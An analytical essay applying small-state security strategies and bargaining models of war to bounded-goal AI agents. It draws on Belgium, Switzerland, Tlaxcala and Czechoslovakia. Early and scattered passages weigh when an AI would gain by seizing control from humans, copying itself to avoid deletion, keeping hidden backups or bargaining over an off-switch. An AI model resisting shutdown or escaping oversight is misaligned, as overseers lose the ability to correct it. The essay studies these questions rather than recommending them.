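# Small-state security strategies as models for AI agents that cannot outgrow their rivals

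## The problem of security for an agent with limited wants

Small-state security strategies are the methods by which countries too weak to defeat their likely attackers try to stay independent. Some declare neutrality, while others join alliances, side with the power they fear most, accept a protector, or make their territory so hard to conquer that attacking isn't worthwhile. These methods are also relevant to whether an AI with limited wants could be secure beside much stronger actors without trying to become the strongest.

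The AI in question is a bounded-goal agent, which means that limited resources can completely satisfy its final goal (what it wants for its own sake). Such agents may well emerge. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that some of the unintended preferences AIs might develop would take few resources to satisfy. But even an AI whose only goal is to keep one particular car red has reason to want more than paint and a garage, because a stronger actor could take the car or switch the AI off. It has reason to want locks and guards, and then the money and influence to get them. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that these defences would never be enough.

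Some things, especially power, are useful for so many final goals that agents with very different goals may all pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined the idea for an agent with randomly generated goals and found it partly true. Its predictive value is limited because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a weak agent lacks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues separately that an agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach a goal, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one.

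*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares the value to an AI of staying under human control with the value of seizing control. If the AI earns the same reward in every period, values the next period's reward at 99% of the current one's, and faces a 1% chance per period that humans shut it down, staying under human control is worth about 50 periods' reward. Seizing control is worth 99, minus any reward lost in the seizure, so it is the better option if that loss is below about 49. But this model assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, seizing control is better only when the chance of success is above roughly 51%, even if the attempt itself loses no reward, so an AI with a 2% chance does far better by staying under human control.

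An AI that copies itself onto extra servers only so that nobody can delete it looks, from the outside, much like an AI preparing to seize control. This is a security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond. In a related result, Saklakov finds that if humans know an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, they have reason to shut it down first.

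Small states want to survive and often do, although they face the same problem. They cannot become the strongest, and if they arm too eagerly they may alarm the neighbour they fear.

### What small states do

Scholars disagree about what makes a state small. Most academic definitions use population and set the limit at 10 or 15 million, according to *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017), which adds that more than half the members of the United Nations have fewer than 10 million people. Other definitions treat size as a relationship. *Security Strategies of Small States in a Changing World* (Vaicekauskaitė, 2017) cites Robert Rothstein's 1969 definition, in which a small power recognises that it cannot obtain security by its own capabilities, and other states recognise this too. The relational sense, unlike the population one, carries over to AI. In a simple form,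 it counts a state as small if it could not defeat its strongest likely attacker alone, whatever its land area. Ukraine, for example, is small relative to Russia even though it covers more land than Germany.

A neutral state declares that it will not take sides in a war, whether or not other states have promised to respect its neutrality. Thorhallsson and Steinsson explain that its survival depends largely on showing larger states that it is truly neutral and no threat to them. Neutrality may be the only reasonable course for a buffer state, which lies between two rival powers.

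A state that looks for allies is usually balancing, which means arming or joining others against the most threatening power. Its main worry is abandonment, an ally's failure to help when obliged to, although the studies that Thorhallsson and Steinsson review find that allies keep their commitments in most cases.

Bandwagoning means joining the most threatening power. Stephen Walt expects it of the weakest states, which add little to any coalition against the threat. Eric Labs argues that weak states do it as rarely as great powers do.

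Shelter is protection that a small state receives from a stronger state or an institution, usually with some loss of freedom of action. Vaicekauskaitė points out that the protector may put pressure on the small state or interfere in its domestic and foreign affairs.

Costly resistance means making sure that a conqueror would lose more than the conquest is worth. Geography sometimes provides this protection, as a lagoon did for Venice and wide rivers did for Holland. Otherwise, the state needs arms and a population prepared to fight.

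### The bargaining model of war

The political scientist James Fearon's model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) makes these strategies comparable. It starts from the fact that war is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree on a settlement beforehand and keep what fighting would destroy. Suppose two people are dividing 100 dollars. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth 30 dollars on average to each of them (half of 100, less 20), so any split that gives both more than 30 is better than fighting.

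The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. Suppose the stake, meaning everything the two sides might fight over, is worth 1. The weaker side holds a share w and the stronger side holds the rest.

1. If the stronger side attacks, it wins with probability p and takes the whole stake. With probability 1 − p it loses and ends up with nothing. On average it comes away with p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p.
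2. Fighting costs it c whether it wins or loses, so an attack is worth p − c.
3. Leaving the weaker side alone is worth what the stronger side already holds, 1 − w.
4. An attack therefore pays only if p − c is greater than 1 − w. Rearranging, it pays only if w is greater than 1 − p + c.

So the stronger side gains nothing by attacking while the weaker side holds no more than 1 − p + c of the stake. (This assumes that the stronger side is neutral about risk. If it dislikes gambling, the weaker side can hold somewhat more.)

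The cost of conquest, c, is what the stronger side loses by fighting, including penalties imposed by others, as a share of what is at stake. Because c is a ratio, it can be large even when neither side expects much damage. Fearon points out that this happens when two states see little to gain from beating each other. Comparing the two sides' armies is also not enough to determine p. Thorhallsson and Steinsson cite Ivan Arreguín-Toft's finding that small actors have done better than large ones in wars since 1950, partly because the large side is often willing to commit only some of its resources.

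Suppose the stronger side would win 98 times in 100. If war costs it 5% of the stake, the weaker side can hold 1 − 0.98 + 0.05 = 0.07, or 7%, before an attack pays. If war costs only 0.1%, the weaker side can hold 1 − 0.98 + 0.001 = 0.021, or 2.1%. An agent that needs less than this could in principle be safe without matching its rival. It might need far less. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical AI that could mostly satisfy its goals with the energy from a single nuclear power plant. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 0.03% of the roughly 30,000 generated worldwide.

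The 2.1% limit is more fragile than the 7% limit because nearly all of it comes from the term 1 − p, the small chance that the stronger side loses the war and everything it owns. Great powers that lose wars against small countries seldom lose everything, and usually just withdraw. Suppose that defeat leaves the stronger side with what it held before, minus the cost of the war. An attack then gains it w with probability p and loses it c for certain, so attacking is worthwhile whenever w is greater than c/p. With c at 0.05 the weaker side can still hold 5.1%, but with c at 0.001 it can hold only 0.1%. The AI with its one power plant would be below even that limit.

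Whether the agent's wants still fit within its safe share, the portion it can hold without making an attack worthwhile, depends on how far ahead the rival gets. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems, but only to systems with a broadly human level of power, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power widens. Humans who step on an ant-hill lose almost nothing, and no bargaining model describes what they are doing. As a rival's superiority grows, its probability of winning (p) approaches 1 and its losses from fighting (c) approach 0, so the safe share shrinks to nothing.

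The weaker side can end up with less than it could hold without tempting an attack, because the stronger side can threaten instead of fighting. In another version of the model, Fearon lets one side seize part of the stake, and the other must then accept the loss or go to war. When both sides know everything relevant, the first side takes as much as it can without making war the better choice for its victim. A weaker side with a 2% chance of winning and war costs above 2% of the stake would give up everything. It can keep something only if the stronger side believes it would fight at a loss. Fearon suggests that small states sometimes fight losing wars to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. A bounded-goal agent may find it easier to convince others that it won't yield, because if its goal fails completely below some minimum, it has little left to lose by fighting for that minimum.

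### What each strategy changes

The table below starts from p = 0.98 and c = 0.05 and then changes one thing at a time. The changes are invented for illustration. The third column uses 1 − p + c, and the last uses c/p, which applies to an attacker that risks only the cost of the war.

| Strategy | What changes | Safe share, attacker risks everything | Safe share, attacker risks only the cost of war |
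|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% | 5.1% |
| Costly resistance | c rises to 0.15 | 17% | 15.3% |
| Neutrality | The prize is worth a fifth as much to the attacker, so c rises to 0.25 | 27% | 25.5% |
| Alliance | An ally would cut p to 0.60, and the attacker thinks it will come half the time, so p averages 0.79 | 26% | 6.3% |
| Shelter | As for an alliance, but the protector takes 5% of the stake as its price | 21% | 1.3% |
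| Bandwagoning | p and c stay the same, and the weaker side gives up part of its holding | 7% | 5.1% |

Neutrality works by raising c, the ratio of a conqueror's losses to the prize. A conqueror has less to gain from a neutral country that trades with everyone and lets no foreign army use its territory. If the prize shrinks to a fifth of its size while the losses stay the same, c rises fivefold.

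Alliances and shelter work mainly by lowering p, so they deter an attacker only to the extent that it believes help will come. If the attacker in the table put the chance of help at 10% instead of 50%, the alliance would protect 10.8% of the stake instead of 26%. Lowering p does little against an attacker that can lose a war and go home. To deter that kind of attacker, allies also have to raise its costs, for example through sanctions.

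Bandwagoning leaves the attacker as strong as before. The weaker side concedes enough that attacking it is no longer worthwhile, and it may also make itself useful, so that the stronger side would lose its services by going to war. Its security then depends on the stronger side not demanding more later.

### Why bargains fail

If both sides would always prefer some division of the stake to fighting, we need to explain why wars still happen. Fearon gives private information and commitment problems as the two main reasons why rational governments fail to agree on such a division. A third possible reason, that some prizes can't be divided, seems weaker because the sides can usually make up the difference with money or with concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too. These explanations don't predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*,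 a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a given war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Private information is what one side knows about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other side does not. Consider a state that holds 5% of the stake and faces an attacker that would win a war with probability p = 0.98. If war would cost the attacker 5% of the stake, the state is safe, because it can hold up to 7% before an attack becomes worthwhile. But an attacker that wrongly believes the cost is 1% will put that limit at 3%, attack, and learn the true cost in the war that follows.

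The weaker side cannot fix this just by announcing how hard it will fight, because a state with no intention of fighting would announce the same thing. Fearon shows that the stronger side therefore does best to ignore the announcement. An announcement is credible when the state also does something expensive, such as building new weapons, mobilising troops or signing an alliance. But some facts lose their value once the enemy learns them. In 1904, just before Japan went to war with Russia, the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning, provided it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining to the Russians how it planned to use that intelligence would have spoiled the plan.

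Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AI systems because AI capabilities are hard to measure, developers know little about how a trained system will pursue its goals, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. A weak AI would face the Japanese difficulty in an acute form. A hidden backup copy protects it only while the copy stays hidden, but the copy can't deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

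A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. Both prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon compares one form of the problem to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. When striking first brings a large enough advantage, neither side can trust the other's promise not to attack.

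A more common form arises when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose the weaker side's chance of winning a war is q₁ now and will be q₂ from the next period on. Let δ be the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one, and measure the stronger side's war cost c against one period's worth of the stake. In Fearon's model the stronger side does better to attack at once if

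δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If the weaker side's chances are about to rise from 2% to 10% and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.01 × c. An attack is then worthwhile unless the losses from it exceed seven periods' worth of the stake, and the whole future is worth only ten. The threshold is this high partly because, in the model, the rising side sets the terms from then on. Still, the result shows why growth is dangerous for a weak party. Growing stronger would raise the share it can safely hold, but the prospect of that growth gives its rival a reason to attack first, even if the rival fears no later attack, because it would have to accept a worse peace.

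The same trouble appears when the thing in dispute is a source of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. Agreeing to have one makes an AI weaker, so it would have less to bargain with if humans then asked for more.

An agent's growth should be less of a threat to its rivals if its wants are limited. The rising state in Fearon's model demands more because it always prefers a larger share to a smaller one. An agent that can fully achieve its goal with 1% of the stake has no direct use for the other 99%, and a rival that was certain of this would have much less to fear from the agent's growth. To be certain, the rival would have to check what the agent wants and whether it would come to see some of the 99% as protection for its 1%.

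## Neutrality: Belgium and Switzerland in two world wars

Belgium and Switzerland were both small, armed and neutral, and the great powers had recognised their neutrality by treaty. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 and again in 1940. It did not invade Switzerland in either war, although German officers drew up plans to do so in 1940.

Simpson (2018), in *Realism, Small States and Neutrality*, lists four duties of a neutral state: to take no part in other states' wars, to start none, to defend its own neutrality, and to avoid policies that could lead to war. Some states accept these duties voluntarily, while others are bound to them by an international agreement, which Simpson calls neutralisation. Belgium was a clear case of neutralisation. Simpson counts Switzerland as voluntarily neutral, but Raabe (2026), in *Switzerland's Neutrality*, points out that the European powers recognised Swiss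 neutrality in 1815 partly out of self-interest, because they preferred a neutral Switzerland to one under a rival's control.

A neutral state that depends on other states' convenience is in trouble when their interests change. Simpson's example is Melos, a small Greek island that traded on good terms with Athens before the Peloponnesian War of the fifth century BC. Athens accepted its neutrality at first. It later decided that Melos would be dangerous if it joined Sparta, Athens' enemy, so the Athenians besieged the island, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

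According to Stănescu's *A Small State's Security Strategy in a Changing World*, the political scientist Efraim Karsh argued in 1988 that to stay safe, a neutral should look harmless and also offer diplomatic and humanitarian services, which can make it worth more to the great powers independent than conquered. Hans Morgenthau, writing in 1939, thought that the neutrality of Europe's small states depended on the balance of power. In the bargaining model, both mechanisms make conquest less attractive. The attacker loses the neutral's services in Karsh's account, while in Morgenthau's it has to deal with rival powers that don't want it to have the territory.

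### What the guarantee did for Belgium

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed its independence and permanent neutrality, largely so that none of them would control it. The arrangement held in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war. Britain signed a treaty with each of them, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever one violated its neutrality, and neither did.

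By 1914 Germany had enemies on two sides. Its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which they expected to mobilise slowly. France had fortified its border with Germany, so they planned to go round the fortresses through Belgium. On 2 August Germany demanded passage for its army, promising to withdraw after the war and pay for any damage. Belgium refused. German troops crossed the border on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

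The guarantee did help bring Britain into the war. The British cabinet was divided over whether to fight for France until the invasion of Belgium persuaded most ministers to support war. Historians still disagree about whether Britain would have joined anyway to stop Germany from dominating Europe. Either way, Britain fought on Belgium's side until Germany's defeat in 1918, and Belgium recovered its independence after four years of occupation.

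The guarantee was a weaker deterrent than one would expect from five signatories. Germany had inherited Prussia's promise and was the one breaking it. Austria was Germany's ally, and France and Russia were already its enemies. Only Britain could make invading Belgium much riskier, and German leaders didn't think the added risk was enough to hold them back. Britain could send about 100,000 men in the first weeks, while Germany was using about 1.5 million in the campaign. The German generals hoped to beat France before British money and sea power made a difference. Britain had also been much less clear than in 1870 about whether it would fight for Belgium, because its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, could not promise intervention without the cabinet's agreement.

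Beating France, meanwhile, was worth much more to Germany than owning Belgium. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose it was worth ten times as much, and that marching through Belgium raised Germany's chance of beating France by 20 percentage points. The passage was then worth twice as much as owning Belgium. If German leaders thought British intervention would take back 5 of those 20 points, the passage was still worth one and a half times as much. A neutral state can therefore be worth invading even if it is harmless and has little value in itself.

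After the First World War, Belgium made a military agreement with France. It ended the agreement in 1936, after Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, and returned to neutrality, this time by choice. Britain and France still promised to help, and in 1937 Germany promised to respect Belgian territory. But Belgium was now reluctant to make joint military plans with France and Britain, because Germany might use them as a pretext to invade. It also would not let French or British armies in before a German attack.

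That attack came on 10 May 1940. Germany used Belgium as a route to France, as it had in 1914, but this time also to draw Allied troops away from its main attack. Many of the best French and British troops hurried north into Belgium, while the strongest German force came through the Ardennes, further south, and cut them off. Belgium surrendered after 18 days.

### Why Germany did not invade Switzerland

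Swiss accounts have tended to credit either the army or the banks with keeping the country out of the war. The historian Christophe Farquet thinks that both mattered much less than geography and German strategy. In *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (2022), he draws on Swiss, British and French diplomatic papers and separates the period before the fall of France in June 1940 from the period after it.

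Before June 1940, no German war plan included the conquest of Switzerland. The Jura mountains and the Alps made it a slow way round the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications. An attack there was also unlikely to draw in large Allied armies, because they could not easily have come to Switzerland's aid, and the Germans could not have encircled the French from there. Hitler remarked in August 1939 that Switzerland covered his flank. The Swiss army could probably have held out for about two days, until French divisions arrived, but not much longer without them.

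The danger was greater after France's defeat. Between June and October 1940, German staff officers drafted eight plans, generally known as Operation Tannenbaum, for invading Switzerland. Six of them required between 9 and 11.5 divisions, compared with the about 140 that Germany had just used against France and the Low Countries. The planning stopped in November.

The army's reputation as the country's saviour rests largely on the *réduit national*, a redoubt in the Alps to which most of the remaining troops withdrew in the summer of 1940. The redoubt was not ready that year, and withdrawing to it meant abandoning the main cities to an invader. Switzerland also cut its forces from about 450,000 men to 150,000 between July and October, a reduction Germany wanted. Farquet regards the redoubt as mainly a political gesture that made this retreat look like resistance.

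Morale was low too. According to the Independent Commission of Experts' *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), an army report of August 1940 found that 75% of the troops no longer believed they would receive an order to fight if Germany attacked. In October, German planners assumed that Switzerland would surrender quickly, although the commission thinks they may have been wrong. German officers did rate Swiss soldiers as good fighters, so the army may have deterred Germany somewhat, but the planners showed little fear of it.

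The evidence for the threat to the railway tunnels is better, because a senior German official took it seriously at the time. The Gotthard and Simplon lines carried German coal to Italy, more than three times as much in 1941 as in 1939. The main alternative was the Brenner route through Austria. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the second-ranking official in the German foreign ministry, wrote to his minister in 1940 that Switzerland could not seriously resist an attack but would probably blow up the tunnels. He believed this even though the Swiss did not finish preparing the demolitions until 1942.

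Switzerland could not defend its territory, but it could destroy its tunnels, which were part of what made it valuable. The tunnels also exposed it to pressure. In June 1940 Germany's chief trade negotiator threatened war if Switzerland blocked the traffic through them.

Italy was another obstacle. From August, German planners counted on Italian help with an invasion, but Italy was reluctant to have a longer border with Germany and preferred to keep Switzerland as a buffer state. Hitler was also occupied with Britain, then with preparing to attack the Soviet Union. An invasion would have tied down troops in the mountains for little gain.

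### Gold, credit and arms

The other explanation is that Switzerland was too useful to Germany to be worth conquering. The Swiss parliament and government created the Independent Commission of Experts in December 1996, after foreign criticism of the country's wartime gold trade and of unclaimed accounts in its banks. The commission, usually called the Bergier Commission after the historian who led it, Jean-François Bergier, had privileged access to company archives.

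The commission's findings badly damaged Switzerland's image as a plucky neutral. Deseret News (2001) reported its conclusion that Switzerland had been part of Germany's economic lifeline and that Swiss help to German companies had included trading in stolen securities. The Swiss government also gave export credits that paid for arms and other vital goods for Germany and Italy. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss violated neutrality, funded Nazis*, the commission's experts called this a clear violation of neutrality.

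But the dates don't fit well with the idea that Switzerland survived because it helped Germany. Swiss arms exports went almost entirely to the Allies until June 1940, so they can't explain why Germany left Switzerland out of its attack in May. On 9 August, Switzerland agreed to give Germany a credit of 124 million francs, mainly for war materials, and to restrict Swiss trade with Britain. German officers drafted new invasion plans on 8 August and again on 12 August, after the agreement. Farquet finds that Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, sold no gold to Swiss banks between June and October, when the invasion plans were active. The large gold sales came mainly in 1942 and 1943.

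The evidence is weak that Germany spared Switzerland because its leaders foresaw how useful Swiss banks would become. The usual source is a remark by the Reichsbank's vice-president, Emil Puhl, that the freely exchangeable Swiss franc was a reason to leave Switzerland free. But Puhl made it in November 1940, when the invasion planning was ending, and it survives only at second hand. Farquet finds no German document from that summer that firmly supports the idea. Other currencies were still usable then, and Germany invaded the Netherlands even though it had used Dutch banks more than Swiss ones between the wars.

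Germany was also in the stronger bargaining position. It supplied Switzerland's coal and cut deliveries sharply from 11 June, as the trade talks reached a critical stage. The Swiss produced only about half of the calories they ate. The credits therefore look more like concessions under pressure than payment for independence, although they may have helped to keep relations calm, especially later in the war. The Independent Commission of Experts describes Swiss defence after the summer of 1940 as a mixture of economic cooperation, political civility and military readiness. This description covers what the Swiss were trying to do but doesn't establish how far their approach influenced Hitler.

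Neutrality can't explain much of the difference between the two countries. Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg were all neutral when Germany invaded them in the spring of 1940. Switzerland's neutrality was far from perfect, because the commander of its army, General Henri Guisan, had secretly arranged for French troops to help if Germany attacked. The Germans found documents about this arrangement in France in June 1940 and still did not invade.

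Neutrality meant that Germany did not have to defeat Switzerland. An open alliance with France would have made Switzerland an enemy from the start. Beyond neutrality, terrain mattered most in the spring of 1940. The outcome that summer owed more to Italy, the luck of Hitler having larger targets, and the tunnels, since Switzerland was useful mostly for its railway.

### The duel with three people

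A puzzle from game theory shows why standing aside can be the weakest party's best strategy. Three people, A, B and C, take turns shooting at one another, in that order, until only one is alive. A hits with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3, and C never misses. All three know these probabilities, and any of them may miss on purpose.

A does best to waste the first shot. Here is what follows:

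1. B shoots at C, because C would otherwise kill B on the next turn. (C would choose B over A as the more dangerous opponent.)
2. B hits with probability 2/3. A and B are then alone, and it is A's turn. Call A's chance of winning from here x. A wins at once with probability 1/3. If A misses (2/3) and B also misses (1/3), they are back where they started. So x = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3)x, which gives x = 3/7. B's chance is 4/7.
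3. B misses with probability 1/3. C then kills B, and A gets one shot at C. A wins with probability 1/3, and otherwise C wins.

Adding up the branches gives each player's chance of survival:

- A: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, about 40%
- B: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, about 38%
- C: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, about 22%

A, the worst shot, has the best chance, and the perfect shot has the worst. If A had aimed at C, A's chance would have been 59/189, or 31%, because a hit would have left A facing B, with B shooting first. Aiming at B would have lowered it to 50/189, or 26%, because a hit would have left A facing C. By missing, A lets the two stronger players fight each other and then gets the first shot at the winner.

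Belgium could not benefit in this way because it lay on Germany's route into France. In the duel, B gives up a shot at C in order to shoot at A, but Germany invaded Belgium in order to attack France. Belgium also had roads, railways and a coast that the belligerents could use, while the players in the duel have nothing their rivals can use. Everyone can see that A is staying out of the fight, but a belligerent must also believe that a neutral can keep the other side off its territory. In its ultimatum of August 1914, Germany claimed that France was about to march through Belgium.

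Switzerland was better placed than Belgium, since Germany and France could fight without crossing it. The danger came when France fell, because in the model the duel's winner always turns on the last survivor. A's good odds depend on hitting one time in three at that point. If A hits only 2% of the time, the same calculation gives a survival chance of 2.6%, and missing on purpose hardly improves it. A very weak neutral therefore needs the winner to lose interest or to have somebody else to fight, as Germany still had with Britain and soon had with the Soviet Union.

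### Swiss neutrality in 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the argument over what Swiss neutrality requires. According to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*, the Swiss government hesitated briefly, then adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia under international pressure. It had made a similar concession during the Cold War. Raabe notes that in 1951, under American pressure, Switzerland informally agreed to restrict exports of strategic goods to the Eastern Bloc.

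Opponents of the sanctions forced a national vote on a stricter neutrality rule. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the proposal would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and banned sanctions against countries at war, apart from United Nations sanctions and steps to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of voters rejected it, according to AFP's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland would remain neutral, join no military alliance and continue to decide on sanctions case by case.

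Two months later voters loosened the rules on arms exports, with 54.3% in favour. Switzerland may now supply 36 partner states, most of them Western, even if they are at war, as long as this is compatible with its neutrality and its foreign and security interests. Buyers will no longer always need Swiss consent to pass the weapons on. Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal, as Keaten reports in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026).

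President Guy Parmelin's case for the change resembles Karsh's theory. In Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026), Parmelin argues that the Swiss arms industry can't survive on domestic orders and must make itself indispensable to its partners. But Karsh's neutral state is useful to the great powers in general, while Swiss arms will be useful mainly to one side. Switzerland can take that risk more easily than Belgium could in 1914, because a Russian army would have to cross NATO territory to reach it.

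## Taking sides: Tlaxcala in 1519 and Czechoslovakia in 1938

Neutrality is little use to a state when a stronger power wants its land. Tlaxcala, in what is now central Mexico, and Czechoslovakia both faced a hostile power along most of their borders, and both looked for strong partners. Tlaxcala joined the Spanish invaders it had just been fighting and kept some of its rewards for 300 years. Czechoslovakia had treaties with France and the Soviet Union, but neither country fought for it when Germany threatened it in 1938.

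### Tlaxcala's bargain with Cortés

In 1519 Tlaxcala was a confederation of four republics with about 150,000 people, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. The Aztec empire surrounded it and blockaded its trade but had never conquered it. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast that April with about 500 soldiers and marched into Tlaxcalan territory around the start of September. The Tlaxcalans fought him for about two weeks, killing few Spaniards and losing many of their own men, then made peace and joined him.

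The historian Ross Hassig thinks Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed the Spaniards if it had accepted the losses. Its leaders may have decided the Spaniards were more useful as allies. Spanish cavalry and guns could break open an Aztec line, and Tlaxcalan warriors could then pour through the gap.

Joining Cortés was bandwagoning, in that he was the immediate enemy. It was also balancing, because the Aztecs had threatened Tlaxcala for decades and a few hundred Spaniards did not yet look like the greater danger. But Spanish power kept growing as new ships brought more men and horses.

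Tlaxcala's help mattered most after the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys offered Tlaxcala peace if it turned on the Spaniards, and one of its commanders, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the older lords refused. Later Tlaxcalan accounts say that Cortés promised Tlaxcala a share of the spoils, control of neighbouring territory and permanent freedom from tribute.

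Tlaxcala fed and sheltered the Spaniards, then supplied thousands of warriors. Its people cut timber for 13 small warships, and porters carried the pieces over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged for deserting during the campaign, but Tlaxcala kept fighting on the Spanish side. When the city fell in August 1521, the besieging army had about 900 Spaniards and many tens of thousands of allies from several indigenous groups, including the Tlaxcalans. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats the conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover, although critics reply that smallpox accounted for much of the conquerors' success.

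### What the Crown granted and how it wore away

The Spanish Crown usually rewarded conquistadors with encomiendas, rights to the labour and tribute of an indigenous community, but Tlaxcala escaped this. In 1535 Charles V promised that the province would always belong directly to the Crown, and he gave its capital a coat of arms and the title of loyal city. A council of Tlaxcalan nobles, supervised by a Spanish official, ran local affairs.

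Not all of the Spaniards' allies were treated this well. The neighbouring town of Huejotzingo had also helped Cortés, but in 1560 its council complained to the king that the town was paying a crushing tribute. The council pointed out that Huejotzingo had never fought the Spaniards, while Tlaxcala had. But Tlaxcala had contributed more, and it was unusually good at pressing its case, sending several delegations to Spain during the 16th century to ask for more privileges.

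Tlaxcala first lost its promised freedom from tribute. By the 1530s it was delivering maize to the Crown every year, and it later had to pay taxes in money as well. Its council petitioned against these burdens for almost two centuries. Tlaxcala also had to send labourers to build the new Spanish city of Puebla, and Spanish ranchers moved onto its land despite royal orders protecting it. Epidemics killed most of its people during the sixteenth century, leaving it with fewer soldiers to offer and fewer farmers to hold the land.

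The Crown became generous again when it needed Tlaxcalans as settlers. In 1591 about 400 families agreed to move to the northern frontier, where Spain had been fighting nomadic peoples for decades. In return the Crown made them hidalgos (the lowest rank of Spanish nobility), exempted them from tribute, and gave them the right to carry arms and ride saddled horses.

Some privileges lasted as long as Spanish rule. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection that includes a volume of royal grants to the Tlaxcalans, in papers dated from 1732 to 1808. The library notes that the Tlaxcalans were still citing their services to Cortés. By then the benefits went largely to nobles. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* describes a member of the Salazars, a noble Tlaxcalan family, whose rank helped him qualify as a master goldworker. The authorities made him swear never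 to take a non-Spanish apprentice.

In the 1780s the Crown placed Tlaxcala under the government of Puebla, but Tlaxcala won back its separation in 1793. Its special status ended with Mexican independence in 1821. Spain's promise had lasted in some form for three centuries, and most of Tlaxcala's neighbours did worse. But Tlaxcala, which had been independent in 1519, was now a favoured place inside an empire, and after 1521 its only way to make Spain keep its word was to petition. In this respect it resembled a state under shelter more than an ally.

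### Being needed by a winning side

In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose model mathematically when a weak state is safe. Each state has some resources, and any coalition with more than half of the total can take everything from the rest. A state is essential if at least one such coalition needs its resources to stay above half. They prove that essential states can avoid elimination and that the others cannot count on doing so.

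Suppose A has 48 units of resources, B has 46 and C has 6. None of them has a majority, but any two together do. C is essential because A can beat B only with C's help.

Suppose that A and B plan to divide C between them. C can give 2 units to A, which brings A to exactly 50. No coalition can now beat A, and A can't beat B and C together. B won't help A attack C, because any further gain would let A destroy B next. C therefore survives with its remaining 4 units.

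If A starts with 52 instead, C is in trouble, because A can win alone. A small state can also be useless when there is no dominant power. With four states holding 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the large ones can win together, and the small one can't turn a losing side into a winning one.

In 1520 Tlaxcala was in nearly the same position as C in the first example. The Spaniards probably could not have retaken Tenochtitlan without Tlaxcala, and the Aztecs might have defeated the Spaniards with its help. When Tlaxcala helped Spain win in 1521, Spain moved into the position of the state with 52 and Tlaxcala was no longer essential. A country that joined a rising AI superpower could face the same problem.

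The theorem rests on a simplified model in which the larger side always wins, fighting uses up no resources, and everyone can see who needs whom. It also guarantees only that an essential state survives, so C may have to give up some of what it owns to do so.

### Two treaties that failed together

Czechoslovakia became independent in 1918. By 1938 it had about 15 million people, including about 3 million German speakers, most of them in the border districts known as the Sudetenland. France promised in a 1925 treaty to help if Germany attacked. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1935, but was bound by it only if France acted first. Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister and later president, had wanted this condition, partly so that the treaty would not draw his country into a Soviet war.

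The Soviet promise to help Czechoslovakia depended on the French one, so the chance that either treaty would bring help could never be higher than the chance that France would fight. If each ally had a 50% chance of coming and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would come would be 75%. Because the Soviet promise depended on France, the chance of help under the treaties would be at most 50%.

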